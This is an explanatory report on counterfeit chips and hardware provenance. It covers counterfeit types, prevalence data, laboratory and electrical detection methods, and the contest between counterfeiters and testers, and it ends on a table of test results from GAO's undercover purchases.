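# Detecting counterfeit chips and using hardware provenance against chip theft and export-control evasion

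## What makes a chip counterfeit, and how does that differ from smuggled or stolen?

A counterfeit chip is one whose seller misrepresents its maker, type, grade, condition or paperwork. A smuggled chip may be genuine, but someone has moved it across a border illegally. A stolen chip may also be genuine, but someone has taken it from its rightful owner. These problems overlap, since thieves sometimes relabel the chips they steal. Provenance, the evidence of where a chip came from and who has held it, matters for all three.

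The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, reports in *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013) that counterfeits have existed since at least the 1970s but spread widely only from the late 1990s. Shortages during the dot-com boom pushed up prices, recyclers began pulling parts off scrap circuit boards, and tens of thousands of brokers opened websites where hurried buyers could find them. Large-scale export controls on AI chips, and the smuggling that resulted, came much later.

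### From design to scrap

A design house draws up a chip's circuits, often using ready-made blocks from other firms, and sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry builds the circuits up on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon, using a set of photomasks that carry the pattern for each layer. One wafer typically holds hundreds or thousands of identical circuits. An assembly company saws the wafer into dies, each carrying one chip's circuits, and seals each die into a package, the casing that provides the electrical contacts and a surface for markings.

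Test machines then check the chips. The manufacturer destroys those that fail, may sort the rest into performance grades, and usually laser-marks a logo, a part number and production codes on top. Most commercial-grade parts are tested at room temperature or somewhat above it, while military-grade parts often also have to work from −55 °C to +125 °C, and cost more. The buyer is therefore paying partly for a test history that nobody can see, and has to trust the marking. The production codes usually stand for the lot, date and place of manufacture, but only the manufacturer can decode them, as Toohey explained in *Counterfeit Semiconductors* (2011), his testimony to a US Senate committee as the association's president.

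The chip goes from the factory to an authorised distributor or eventually to the open market of independent distributors and brokers. An equipment maker solders it to a board, which someone throws away years later.

*Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor) sorts counterfeits into seven types and places them along this path. Cloning and tampering can both begin with the design, though tampering can also happen at any later stage. A *cloned* chip is an unauthorised copy, made either from stolen design files or by taking a genuine chip apart and working out its circuits. A *tampered* chip contains a deliberate change, for instance one that leaks secrets or makes the chip fail at a chosen moment. Such a change in the die's circuits is a hardware Trojan.

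Foundries and assemblers know better than the design house how many dies came out well. A foundry that understates its yield (the share of working dies on a wafer) can keep the unreported working dies and sell them as *overproduced* chips. A *defective* or out-of-specification chip failed its tests and should have been destroyed or downgraded, but an insider or a thief put it on the market instead.

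Any of the seven types can turn up once chips reach unauthorised distributors. *Forged documentation* requires no work on the chip. The seller invents a test certificate, or copies a real one and ships it with a different lot. An old certificate is hard to check because the manufacturer may no longer have the records.

Most known cases involve chips salvaged from scrap. A *recycled* chip is a used chip taken from old equipment and sold as new. A *remarked* chip has had its original markings replaced with false ones. The same chip is often both. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues) attributes more than 80% of counterfeit incidents to recycled and remarked parts. Workers heat scrap boards over an open flame, bang them until the parts drop out, sand or etch away the old markings, recoat the surface and print new markings. Toohey's testimony repeats a magazine's account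 of a trader in Guiyu, in southeastern China, whose staff relabelled used commercial chips as military ones. The trader said the date codes were all fake, because the chips dated from the 1980s and 1990s and customers wanted something newer. VisionTech, a Florida broker, took in nearly $16 million between 2007 and 2009 by importing almost 60,000 counterfeits from China and selling them as military grade.

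### Four claims about one chip

Anyone who sells a chip makes four claims about it, mostly implicitly. The claim of origin is that the named company made the chip or had it made. The claim of condition is that the chip is new, sound and properly stored. The claim of function is that it does what its part number and grade specify, and nothing else. The claim about holder and place is that the seller is allowed to sell the chip and the buyer is allowed to have it at its destination.

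Each of the four claims needs different evidence. Checking a chip's origin requires comparing it with a reference sample (a chip known to be genuine) or consulting the maker's production records. Traces of wear, heat and rework show its condition. Checking its function requires electrical testing, across the full temperature range if the chip's grade specifies one, though even that may miss a hidden malicious change. Examining the chip can't establish who may hold it or where, so checking that claim requires sales records, licences and knowledge of the chip's location. The table shows how the four claims apply to some typical cases.

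| Case | Origin | Condition | Function | Holder and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used chip sold as new | True | False | Often true at first | Usually true |
| New commercial chip remarked as military | True | True | False at extreme temperatures | Usually true |
| Factory reject sold as good | True | False | False or doubtful | Often false |
| Clone | False | Can be true | Can be true | False if the design is stolen |
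| Extra chips from the real foundry | Disputed | Usually true | Usually true, perhaps untested | False |
| Genuine chip with a hidden change | True | True | False | Can be true |
| Stolen genuine chip | True | True | True | False |
| Genuine AI chip in a forbidden country | True | True | True | False |

The usual counterfeit is a used chip, which is more dangerous than a dead one because it can pass a bench test and then run for months before a hairline crack from its removal makes it fail. The 2013 industry paper describes counterfeiters who move dies from old plastic packages into new sealed ones, which sell at a premium. These are harder to detect because the silicon is genuine and the new package has no earlier marking for an inspector to find.

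Definitions of "counterfeit" differ on whether to include extra chips made by the real foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls on chips, counts any part from an unauthorised contractor as counterfeit, and Guin and his co-authors include overproduction among their seven types. US criminal law is narrower. The Department of Justice's *Trademark Counterfeiting*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, explains that Congress excluded "overrun goods", meaning goods whose producer had permission, at the time of production, to use the mark on goods of that type. A foundry that makes extra wafers during a contract may therefore break the contract without making a "counterfeit" in the criminal sense. Laboratory inspection is of little help in identifying the extra dies, because they come from the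 same masks and production line as the authorised ones. Comparing the number of parts on sale with the number made can help. Omnetics, a connector maker, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever made.

The legal definition leaves another gap at the border. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019) told the Commerce Department that US customs officers have encountered growing numbers of "blank" chips, which arrive without a logo and probably get one later. Officers cannot seize them as counterfeits because the law requires a false mark, and these chips have no mark yet.

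US export controls on AI chips restrict only who may have a chip and where it may be. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes the controls as of December 2024. The Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to certain consumer graphics processors and to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on, and it has since added chips with advanced high-bandwidth memory. The controls cover chips above set performance levels that contain US components or whose makers used US tools or software, so they apply to many chips made outside the US. A licence is the government's permission for a controlled shipment. A re-export is a shipment of controlled goods from one foreign country to another, and it can require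 its own licence. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow.

CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A laboratory could have tested every chip and found nothing wrong, because the false statements were about the buyer and the destination. At the time, neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way to learn who held a chip after export.

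### How much counterfeiting is there?

Nobody knows how many counterfeit chips there are, and the industry association concedes that an accurate measure is impossible. The most careful survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, dates from 2010. The US Navy requested it, and officials questioned 387 manufacturers, distributors, board assemblers, contractors and defence agencies. Of these, 39% had encountered counterfeit electronics between 2005 and 2008, and the yearly number of incidents rose from 3,868 to 9,356 over that period. Each incident was a single encounter with a suspected or confirmed counterfeit and could involve one part or a thousand, so nobody can convert the total into a number of chips. Respondents also kept poor records, and some of the rise may reflect closer inspection.

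Few of these finds reach the authorities. In 2008, the US government's shared database for faulty and suspect parts, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), received 11 reports of suspected counterfeits, by the industry association's count. The survey found 9,356 incidents for that year. The two numbers use different units and cover different groups of firms, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless many incidents went unreported.

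*Counterfeit Parts* (2016), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, later identified some of the reasons. It examined 268 records that defence bodies had labelled as suspected counterfeits in another quality database, and could clearly trace only 10 to GIDEP, although reporting had become mandatory in 2013. Some of the suspicions had quickly proved wrong, but agencies also disagreed about how much evidence a report needed, and nobody checked whether they were filing. GIDEP received 526 reports in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. ERAI, a private company that accepts reports anonymously, received more than 4,000 over the same years, but its reports also came from civilian industry, and GAO did not audit its data. By 2018 GIDEP's yearly count had fallen to 18. Defence officials had earlier credited better purchasing for part of the decline. The industry association did not believe the problem had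 shrunk, and cited the prosecution of a California dealer in which investigators seized more than 160,000 confirmed or suspected counterfeits.

ERAI's figures are the most current. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 suspect or substandard parts, about 69% of them suspected counterfeits. The 2024 total was 1,055, but Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* attributes 248 of those to a single batch of fan assemblies. Apart from that batch, the level has hardly changed since 2022, when ERAI listed 768 parts, followed by 786 in 2023. Independent distributors and test laboratories filed about 80% of the 2025 reports and original component makers 4%, so the count mostly reflects what cautious traders chose to test. Electrical tests also miss many counterfeits. Among the suspected counterfeits of 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. Recycled and remarked parts dominate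 such data, but this may partly be because current test standards are aimed mainly at those two types. A good clone, or an extra chip made by the real foundry, would rarely be counted.

The number of customs seizures depends heavily on enforcement decisions. US officers made 447 seizures of counterfeit semiconductors in fiscal 2015 and 123 two years later. In 2008, they began blacking out the production codes in photographs they sent to manufacturers for checking, and Toohey testified that interceptions then fell. Test purchases avoid the reporting problem, but the samples have so far been tiny. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), auditors used a fictitious company to buy 16 military-grade parts online, and none were legitimate. Some carried part numbers that no manufacturer had ever used. The results are alarming for those websites, but they don't give a counterfeit rate for the whole market.

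The dollar estimates are much weaker. The most common one, $7.5 billion a year in costs to US chip companies, comes from Toohey's spoken testimony in November 2011, in which he gave no method. Robotics and Automation News' *Fake chips have been around forever, so how can manufacturers fight them?* presents the same figure as a 2017 estimate. Toohey's other well-known number, that up to 15% of the Pentagon's spare and replacement chips are counterfeit, rests on unnamed experts in a 2008 *BusinessWeek* article. Guin, Huang and their co-authors cite an estimate that counterfeits make up about 1% of chip sales. Tom's Hardware reported that the market research firm IHS put the annual "risk" in the five most counterfeited categories at $169 billion. Toohey's figures put world chip sales in 2010 at roughly $300 billion, so $169 billion is too large to be a plausible loss and more likely measures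 the size of the markets exposed.

These numbers provide little information about AI chips. In 2025 chip sales rose by about 26% while reports to ERAI fell by 29%. Akhoundov suggests one explanation is that much of the growth came from high-end AI parts, which are harder to counterfeit. The counts also leave out smuggled chips, because a test laboratory has nothing to report when a chip is genuine but in the wrong country.

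## How do tests reveal a relabelled, used or copied chip?

No single measurement identifies a counterfeit chip, so laboratories look for the traces that particular frauds leave, such as sanding marks from relabelling, old solder from salvage, transistors slowed by use, or the wrong die inside a copy. They start with quick checks that leave the chip intact, then move on to slow or destructive ones if doubts remain or if the chip is meant for a critical use, such as in a satellite. A chip that passes a test may still have defects that the test can't detect.

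### From the paperwork to the die

Inspectors first check that the lot and date codes on the box, the certificate and the chips agree, that the codes have a valid format, and that static-sensitive parts came in antistatic bags. These checks cost almost nothing and can expose a forged certificate or a mixed batch, but a well-copied certificate with plausible codes usually passes.

Visual inspection comes next. The main industry procedure is in the *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), from the engineering standards body SAE International. Tehranipoor's university lecture *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018) describes the procedure: inspectors look over the whole lot, then examine 116 chips closely at magnifications between 3 and 100. The sample size is chosen so that if 2% of a large lot is bad, a random sample contains no bad chip with probability 0.98^116, or just under 10%. A clean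 sample therefore gives 90% confidence that at most 2% of the lot is bad. It gives much less protection when counterfeits are rarer. If one chip in 200 is counterfeit, the sample will contain none 56% of the time. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every counterfeit they examine.

Guin and colleagues show that a low-power microscope can reveal traces of an old marking under the new one, false plating peeling off the leads, leftover solder and, on one Intel chip, the imprint of a heat sink. These signs point to recycled and remarked chips. A freshly packaged clone or an extra chip from the real foundry may show none of them.

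The naked eye is much less reliable. Mehraban, Azmeen-ur-Rahman and Hu (2025), in *WIP*, report that from 2021, electronics students at Oklahoma State University kept finding that their TL074 chips, a common type of amplifier, did not work properly. The vendor was reputable, and for four years staff could not identify the fakes by eye, even though the logos were false. The differences in the logos were obvious under a microscope. However, manufacturers use several versions of their own logos, so an inspector has to know which one belongs on the part.

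Software could do some of this inspection. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) trained an image classifier on 3,387 pictures of genuine chips and 3,000 pictures with digitally added scratches, smudges and fading. The classifier labelled 94.17% of the test pictures correctly and caught 95.11% of the altered ones. The system is designed so that several firms can train it together without sharing their pictures, and in a simulation with 50 participants, it identified all five that had submitted doctored data. But every counterfeit was simulated, and the pictures measured only 64 by 64 pixels, too small to show fine print. The results imply that the classifier flagged 6 or 7% of the genuine chips. In a shipment of 10,000 chips with 100 counterfeits, it would catch about 95 counterfeits and raise more than 600 false alarms. That might be good enough for choosing which chips a person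 should examine, but not for rejecting chips without that examination.

Three more chips from the lot then go through chemical tests. An inspector first wipes the marking with a solvent, which should not smear it. The inspector then applies acetone and two stronger solvents to the package to check for recoating. The original moulded plastic resists them, while a cheap coating over a sanded surface softens or comes off. The test is quick and catches crude remarking, but it misses a used chip that still has its original marking, and a tougher coating can survive it. Mehraban and colleagues report that hobbyists who tried acetone on fake TL074s got inconclusive results. Some counterfeiters remove markings by blasting the surface with fine powder. Laboratories look for the resulting texture at magnifications of 200 or more, often with an electron microscope.

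X-ray imaging shows the die and the fine bond wires that connect it to the package, without opening the package. Tehranipoor's lecture describes five chips that looked alike in photographs apart from a few scratches. An X-ray showed that one had a different die and different wires, and a three-dimensional scan showed that the same chip lacked a connection, probably the ground wire. X-rays work well for finding wrong, missing or cracked dies and broken wires. They can't distinguish a used chip from a new one if the die is the right one, and they don't normally resolve the circuits on the die's surface.

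Acoustic microscopy sends ultrasound through the package, usually with the chip in water, and maps the echoes. The test doesn't destroy the chip, and it clearly shows cracks, voids and separated layers. Rough removal from a board can cause this kind of damage, so the method helps to find recycled chips, but it will miss one that someone removed carefully.

For material analysis, laboratories mostly use X-ray fluorescence. The instrument shines X-rays on the leads, and each element in the metal gives off X-rays at characteristic energies. From these, an analyst can work out the composition and thickness of the plating and compare them with the data sheet. If the maker used pure tin and the leads carry a tin-lead solder, somebody has probably replated them. A handheld instrument can do this test without damaging the chip. The test does not catch counterfeits, including clones, whose leads have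 the right finish. Other instruments identify the plastics and coatings on the package.

Opening the package gives the strongest physical evidence of origin. Technicians dissolve a plastic package with nitric or sulphuric acid, or cut the lid off a ceramic one, and photograph the die at up to 500 times magnification. Many dies carry the maker's name, a part number, photomask numbers and a design year. Another company's logo on the die proves that the chip is counterfeit. A chip with the right die may still be second-hand, overproduced or falsely graded. Opening a chip also destroys it, so the laboratory can only infer the state of the rest of the lot from the samples it opens.

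Examining the separate layers of the die takes far longer. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) say in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that such forensic work takes days to weeks per chip, and that analysts usually need trusted images or layout files for comparison. Laboratories therefore reserve it for a few suspect parts or for searching for hidden circuits.

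### What electrical tests add

The simplest electrical test is a curve trace, in which an instrument applies a varying voltage to each pin and records the current. A missing or damaged die, or one from a different design, often gives the wrong curve. Direct-current tests measure properties such as leakage and output strength, and timing tests measure how quickly signals pass through the chip. Functional tests check that the chip does its job. This can mean writing patterns to a memory chip and reading them back, but testing a processor requires a costly tester and a program written for that chip. Tehranipoor points out that engineers need a description of the design to write the program.

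Tests at extreme temperatures matter most for commercial chips remarked as military-grade, which may work perfectly on a bench. Burn-in, which runs a chip for a long time under heat and electrical stress, also catches many of these chips, along with factory rejects that would soon have failed. It lasts 240 hours for space-grade chips.

Recycled chips often pass all of these tests, which helps explain why so many of the suspected counterfeits in ERAI's records had passed an electrical test.

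The Oklahoma case shows that a cheap electrical test can work very well on one sample and still miss counterfeits later. The researchers measured 21 TL074s from several makers and batches, eight of them counterfeit. On a ±15-volt supply with no signal, the genuine parts drew 1.89 milliamps on average and the fakes 0.42. The team set the threshold at 0.63 milliamps, more than nine standard deviations from either average, which suggested practically no errors. When teaching assistants used the test in class, some fakes passed it and then failed in the students' circuits, probably because they came from other batches. An error rate estimated from one set of counterfeits may be a poor guide to the next, however clearly the test separated the first set from genuine parts.

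In the same experiment, measuring maximum output voltage did not reveal the fakes, because theirs was within the data sheet's limits. But the fakes were slower. In a test amplifier, the genuine part worked up to about 197 kilohertz, and the counterfeits only up to about 22 kilohertz.

### Choosing the tests

To help decide which of the many partial tests are worth running, Guin, Tehranipoor and their co-workers listed the defects that counterfeits have. The version in Tehranipoor's lecture contains 65. Physical defects are either on the outside, in the packing, leads or package, or on the inside, in the bond wires or die. Electrical defects include shifted measurements, such as excessive leakage or delay, and manufacturing faults. Each counterfeit type tends to show some of these defects, and each test finds some of them with a certain probability.

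The probabilities can then be combined. Suppose that one test finds an old marking 60% of the time and another finds it 50% of the time. If they miss it independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%. A planner can do this for every defect and take a weighted average:

coverage = Σ(f × d) / Σf

Here f is how often a defect occurs and d is the chance that the chosen tests find it. The planner looks for the set of tests with the highest coverage within the available time and money.

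SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) uses this approach. It selects a test sequence within cost and time limits at every risk level except the highest, and reports which defects the sequence would miss. It does not cover tampered chips. The calculation is only as good as its estimates, and f is especially hard to estimate because incident records are patchy. Still, it can show a laboratory when two expensive tests mostly find the same defects.

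The standard has five risk levels, based on the part, its supplier and its intended use. The table follows Tehranipoor's account from April 2018. Each level generally includes the tests from the levels above it in the table, but from the second level on, fuller direct-current measurements replace the curve trace.

| Risk level | Tests that the level adds |
|---|---|
| Very low | Visual inspection, solvent tests, X-ray fluorescence, curve trace |
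| Low | Opening the package, X-ray imaging, acoustic microscopy, direct-current measurements at room temperature |
| Moderate | Main timing and functional tests at room temperature |
| High | Full functional tests across the temperature range |
| Critical | Temperature cycling, burn-in and final electrical tests |

SAE International intends its AS6171 test standard for parts that cannot be traced to the original maker, parts from brokers and independent distributors, and other parts that concern the user. The bookseller DIN Media lists the April 2018 revision, SAE International's *Test Methods Standard* (2018), as current. The electrical section, SAE International's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* (2016), lets the user and the laboratory together choose the level of testing according to the risk. SAE reaffirmed that section in June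 2022. It revised a companion standard on avoiding and handling counterfeits, *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025), in November 2025.

In 2018, Tehranipoor criticized the standards for focusing narrowly on recycled and remarked chips, relying on samples, and taking several hours per part. He judged the electrical tests too simple to detect counterfeits and said that no method could detect them with complete confidence without destroying the chip.

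### How use changes a transistor

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. In a working chip, heat and electric fields slowly trap charge and create defects in and around the thin insulating layer under that terminal. The threshold voltage rises, and the transistor switches more slowly. Engineers often approximate the shift after a time t as

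ΔV ≈ A·t^n

The factor A depends on temperature, supply voltage, workload and manufacturing process, and n is small, often about 1/6. With that value, one month of use produces about half the shift that five years produce ((1/60)^(1/6) ≈ 0.5), and one day produces more than a quarter of it.

This makes it easier to tell that a chip has been used than to tell for how long. Under the same formula, doubling the time in use increases the shift by only 12%. The estimated time in use depends on the sixth power of the shift, so measuring the shift 10% too high makes the estimate 77% too high. A buyer who only wants to know whether a chip sold as new has been used can tolerate that error.

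Nobody can easily measure the threshold of each transistor in a finished chip, so the tests measure delay instead. Wang, Han and Tehranipoor (2019), in *System-Level Counterfeit Detection Using On-Chip Ring Oscillator Array*, give the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic gate. Leaving out its size and material constants, the relation is

delay ∝ S / (S − V)^α

where S is the supply voltage, V the threshold voltage and α a constant of the manufacturing process. Take a chip with a 1-volt supply, a threshold of 0.30 volts and an α of 1.3. If five years of use raise the threshold by 20 millivolts, the delay grows by just under 4%. After a month it would have grown by about 2%.

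A ring oscillator can measure such small changes. It is a closed loop of an odd number of inverters, so the signal keeps going round without settling. A counter records how many times the signal goes round in a fixed period. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of reliable chip design, describes how this frequency falls as wear accumulates. The sensor is small and simple. A longer ring covers more of the chip but gives a less precise reading, according to *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023), and in a programmable chip the ring measures its own wear, which can differ from that of the circuit the chip was running.

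But new chips also differ from each other. Wang and colleagues put the variation in threshold voltage at up to 30% in chips with features of 55 nanometres or smaller. In the example above, that would be 90 millivolts, several times the effect of five years of use and enough to make an inverter about 20% slower. A ring varies less because it averages over many transistors, but a slow ring alone is still weak evidence of use, since the chip may have been slow when new.

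One solution, described by Tehranipoor, is a sensor with two adjacent rings, one that runs whenever the chip is working and one that stays off until a measurement. The tester then runs both and compares their speeds. Because the rings share a small patch of silicon, they were almost equally fast at first, so a large gap between them means the chip has been used. Random differences between adjacent transistors set a lower limit on the use that the sensor can detect. The larger drawback is that the designer has to build the sensor into the chip, and most chips already on the market lack one.

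Path-delay fingerprinting needs no special sensor because a tester measures how long signals take along many routes through a chip's existing circuits. Use changes the pattern of delays because some gates switch more often or spend longer under stress, which slows some routes more than others. Guin and colleagues explain that researchers adapted the idea from methods for detecting hardware Trojans. They also describe a related method that uses ordinary production measurements of a chip's lowest working voltage, highest speed and idle current. A program trained only on new chips flags any chip whose measurements fall outside the normal range. Both methods have to allow for variation among new chips, and if that allowance is too wide, lightly used chips pass as new.

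### Two experiments on used chips

Isaka's team avoided the need for reference samples by comparing different parts of the same chip. They worked with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture, so a tester can load ring oscillators and remove them afterwards. Much of the manufacturing variation changes gradually across a die, so rings in neighbouring columns should have similar frequencies. If a circuit has been running in one column but not in the next, the frequencies will differ.

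For *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022), Isaka, Shintani and colleagues bought 35 Artix-7 FPGAs from different distributors to get chips from different production lots. They laid out 42,112 ring oscillators in a grid and compared the spread of frequencies in one column with that in the next. To imitate use, they ran a small test circuit or a simple processor on nine of the chips at 135 °C for between one and six hours. Their method correctly identified the fresh chips and the aged ones, except those that had aged very little. An older method, which looked for clusters in the raw frequencies, failed to detect the aged chips.

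Ageing a chip for hours in a heated laboratory is not quite the same as using it for years in a router. The method also depends on uneven wear, so a design that used the whole chip at a similar rate would presumably leave less contrast between neighbouring parts and be harder to detect. Fixed-function chips are also a problem, because a tester cannot load thousands of ring oscillators into them.

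The second experiment used static random-access memory (SRAM), which almost every processor already has. An SRAM cell consists of two inverters that hold each other in place. When the power comes on, the cell settles at 0 or 1, depending mainly on which transistor has the lower threshold. Holding the same value for a long time wears one side of the cell more than the other, which makes the cell more likely to start at the opposite value. Programs tend to store more zeros than ones, so a used memory tends to start with more ones than zeros, while a new memory starts with a roughly even balance.

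Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Silicon Dating* on the MSP430, a small microcontroller, by switching the memory on 51 times and counting how often its cells started as a 1. The average across 18 new chips was 51.9%, with a standard deviation between chips of 1.5 percentage points. The researchers then used heat and raised voltage to give some chips the equivalent of five years of use while the memory held only zeros. This moved the average by 8.8 points, nearly six standard deviations.

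Real programs leave a weaker trace. When the tester didn't know which of five typical programs a chip had been running, the method correctly classified 84.1% of chips with the equivalent of five years of use and 72.9% of those with five months. When the tester knew the program, the figures rose to 92.0% and 82.8%. The small gain from the extra years is roughly what the ageing formula predicts, since five months of use already produce two-thirds of the five-year shift. Williams and colleagues saw most of the measurable change in the first three to four months.

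The test still missed about one in six of the five-year-old chips when the tester knew nothing about the software. That is too many for a medical device, but the test is fast, does no damage, and works on many chips that were not designed for counterfeit detection. It misses used chips whose software kept the zeros and ones in balance, because both sides of each cell then wear equally.

### Finding a copy that works

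A good clone may be new, have a convincing package and pass every functional test. But unless the counterfeiter copied the layout exactly, the clone's circuits will be in slightly different places from the original's, which affects how the chip interacts with radio waves.

In *A Novel Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel for Counterfeit IC Detection*, Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues aimed a steady 3-gigahertz signal at a working chip and recorded the reflection. When a logic gate switches, its electrical resistance to the supply changes, which changes the strength of the reflection. The reflection therefore varies at the chip's clock frequency and its multiples. The researchers measured the strength at each multiple for the legitimate design and set a permitted range for each. They classed a chip as counterfeit if even one value fell outside its range.

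The researchers loaded an encryption circuit into ten boards with Cyclone V FPGAs. As counterfeits, they used six altered versions of the circuit that did exactly the same job. In three, the software had rearranged the circuit's layout, and in the other three, the researchers had moved it to another part of the chip. The method caught all six and raised no false alarms. But if each board counts as one trial, ten boards without a false alarm are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of about one in four. The experiment also included no chips from a rival foundry and none with years of wear. It shows that reflections can reveal a changed layout, but not how well this works on the chips that brokers sell.

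SRAM start-up patterns can also help reveal copies. Their statistics differ between makers and part numbers, so software trained on genuine chips can detect when a memory does not match its label. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) states that the method cannot find overproduced chips, because their start-up patterns match those of the authorised ones.

Wang and colleagues check the chip together with its circuit board. They run the chip's clock at a frequency at which the board resonates, so that tiny differences in the board's dimensions affect the supply voltage, and therefore the speed of the ring oscillators on the chip. On 30 boards of the same type, the supply voltage varied by 39.8% at resonance and by only 1.8% away from it. A test takes about 40 microseconds. In the experiments it detected every counterfeit system, and told genuine and false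 combinations of chip and board apart with 97.62% confidence. The designer has to include the ring oscillators from the start, and they take up about 1% of the chip's area. The vendor has to recognise each system's signature later, much as with a physical unclonable function.

### When there is no reference sample

Reference samples are often hardest to get for the chips that most need testing. Once a manufacturer stops making a chip, buyers may find it only through distributors and brokers, and a reference sample from another broker could also be counterfeit.

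Laboratories can then compare the chips in a lot with each other, as Guin and colleagues recommend for X-ray images. In one of their examples, chips with the same marking contained dies of two different sizes. At least some of those chips cannot have been what their markings indicated, though the X-ray alone is not enough to identify which. This comparison cannot detect a lot in which every chip is the same fake.

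The data sheet is another substitute. It was enough to reject the first batch of TL074s, whose current draw was outside the genuine part's range of 1.4 to 2.5 milliamps per amplifier. But data sheets set wide limits so that all good chips meet them, and a competent clone or a used chip can meet them too.

Machine learning only partly solves the problem. Many of the newer methods are "one-class", meaning that they learn what normal chips look like and flag the rest. Thummala and colleagues propose one that records a microcontroller's power consumption during a standard task and learns from untampered chips alone. The reflection test works on the same principle. With these methods, a laboratory doesn't need examples of every possible counterfeit, which would be impossible to collect, but it still needs genuine chips for training. Thummala's team also warns that the electrical signatures of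 genuine but aged parts can overlap with those of counterfeits, so a genuine batch that has been in use for ten years may be wrongly flagged.

Of the methods that need no genuine chip, the most promising compare parts of the same chip, as Isaka's does. Lodge and colleagues describe another, which compares signal paths that age quickly with paths that hardly age. These methods test a chip's condition but cannot establish its origin. An unused clone would pass as new because its neighbouring ring oscillators match and its fast-ageing paths have not yet slowed.

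## How have counterfeiters and testers responded to each other?

The best-documented exchange between counterfeiters and testers concerns the top surface of the package. Inspectors could catch early, crude relabelling by looking for scratches and wiping the surface with acetone. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a November 2011 hearing, includes an account of later methods by Thomas Sharpe of SMT Corporation, a US parts distributor with its own test laboratory. In August 2009 SMT warned the Pentagon and its contractors about a new coating that acetone did not remove and that looked like the manufacturer's own surface. In June 2011 it warned them about a way of removing markings that needed no new coating, so there was nothing for acetone to remove. SMT issued a third warning,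 about reconditioned ceramic packages, the day before Sharpe testified.

Laboratories responded with stronger solvents and electron microscopes. Vivek Kamath, who ran Raytheon's supply chain, told the committee that by the time his company had worked out a new test, counterfeiters had found a way around it, and that inspectors now had to look for differences of a few microns. Sharpe was sure that counterfeiters were monitoring what testers could detect. Both men inferred this from the parts they intercepted, and SMT sells testing, but the order of the three warnings fits their account.

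Some sellers exploited the sampling instead of trying to defeat the tests. A supplier in China sent 18 memory chips to be tested on behalf of L-3 Communications, a defence contractor. After those passed as authentic, the supplier sold another 10,000, which L-3 could accept under its own rules without further tests. L-3 noticed a problem only when the chip's failure rate in its cockpit displays rose from 8.5% to 27%. By then it had installed the chips in more than 500 units. Other sellers mix genuine chips into a counterfeit lot. Buyers can counter both methods by testing more chips and choosing them at random from the delivered lot. In another case in the hearing record, a company hired to screen about 300 parts for a Navy aircraft inspected the first 50 and sent on the rest without examining them.

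By 2012, commercial laboratories were selling tests in graded packages. *Can EDA Combat the Rise of Electronic Counterfeiting?* (Koushanfar, Fazzari and colleagues, 2012) describes one with five tiers, from visual inspection to die analysis and comparison with a trusted chip. Newer counterfeits may need the upper tiers more often. *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, summarises a talk in which Bertrand Cambou warned that counterfeiters now copy packaging, serial numbers and the superficial behaviour of a chip's logic. Such a clone would pass a simple functional test. Cambou's company works on chip fingerprinting, and the summary gives no figure for how common these clones are.

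### The investigations of 2011 and 2012

The Senate committee asked large defence contractors and some of their test companies for every suspected counterfeit they found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases covering about 1 million parts, and most of the cases had apparently never reached the Pentagon or the police. Staff traced about 100 cases back through the chain of sellers. More than 70% led to China, and nearly all the rest led to places in Canada and the UK known for reselling Chinese parts. The committee chose which cases to trace, so the percentage may not hold for all 1,800.

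The Senate Armed Services Committee published its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), in May. AINonline's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) says the report faulted both the Pentagon and its contractors for failing to detect, properly test or report counterfeit parts. The defence act that President Obama had already signed on 31 December 2011 included a version of an amendment by the committee's two leaders. Koushanfar and colleagues note that the senators used it to make contractors pay for replacing counterfeits.

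GAO's 16 undercover purchases, none of which turned out to be legitimate, also provide a rare comparison of tests on real counterfeits. SMT examined only 12 of them, because the other four had invented part numbers and needed no test.

| Test | Purchases tested | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 12 | 12 |
| Electron microscope | 12 | 10 |
| Opening the package and examining the die | 12 | 9 |
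| X-ray fluorescence | 12 | 6 |
| Standard solvents | 6 | 4 |
| Stronger solvent | 4 | 3 |
| X-ray imaging | 12 | 3 |
| Package dimensions | 12 | 1 |
| Soldering | 12 | 1 |

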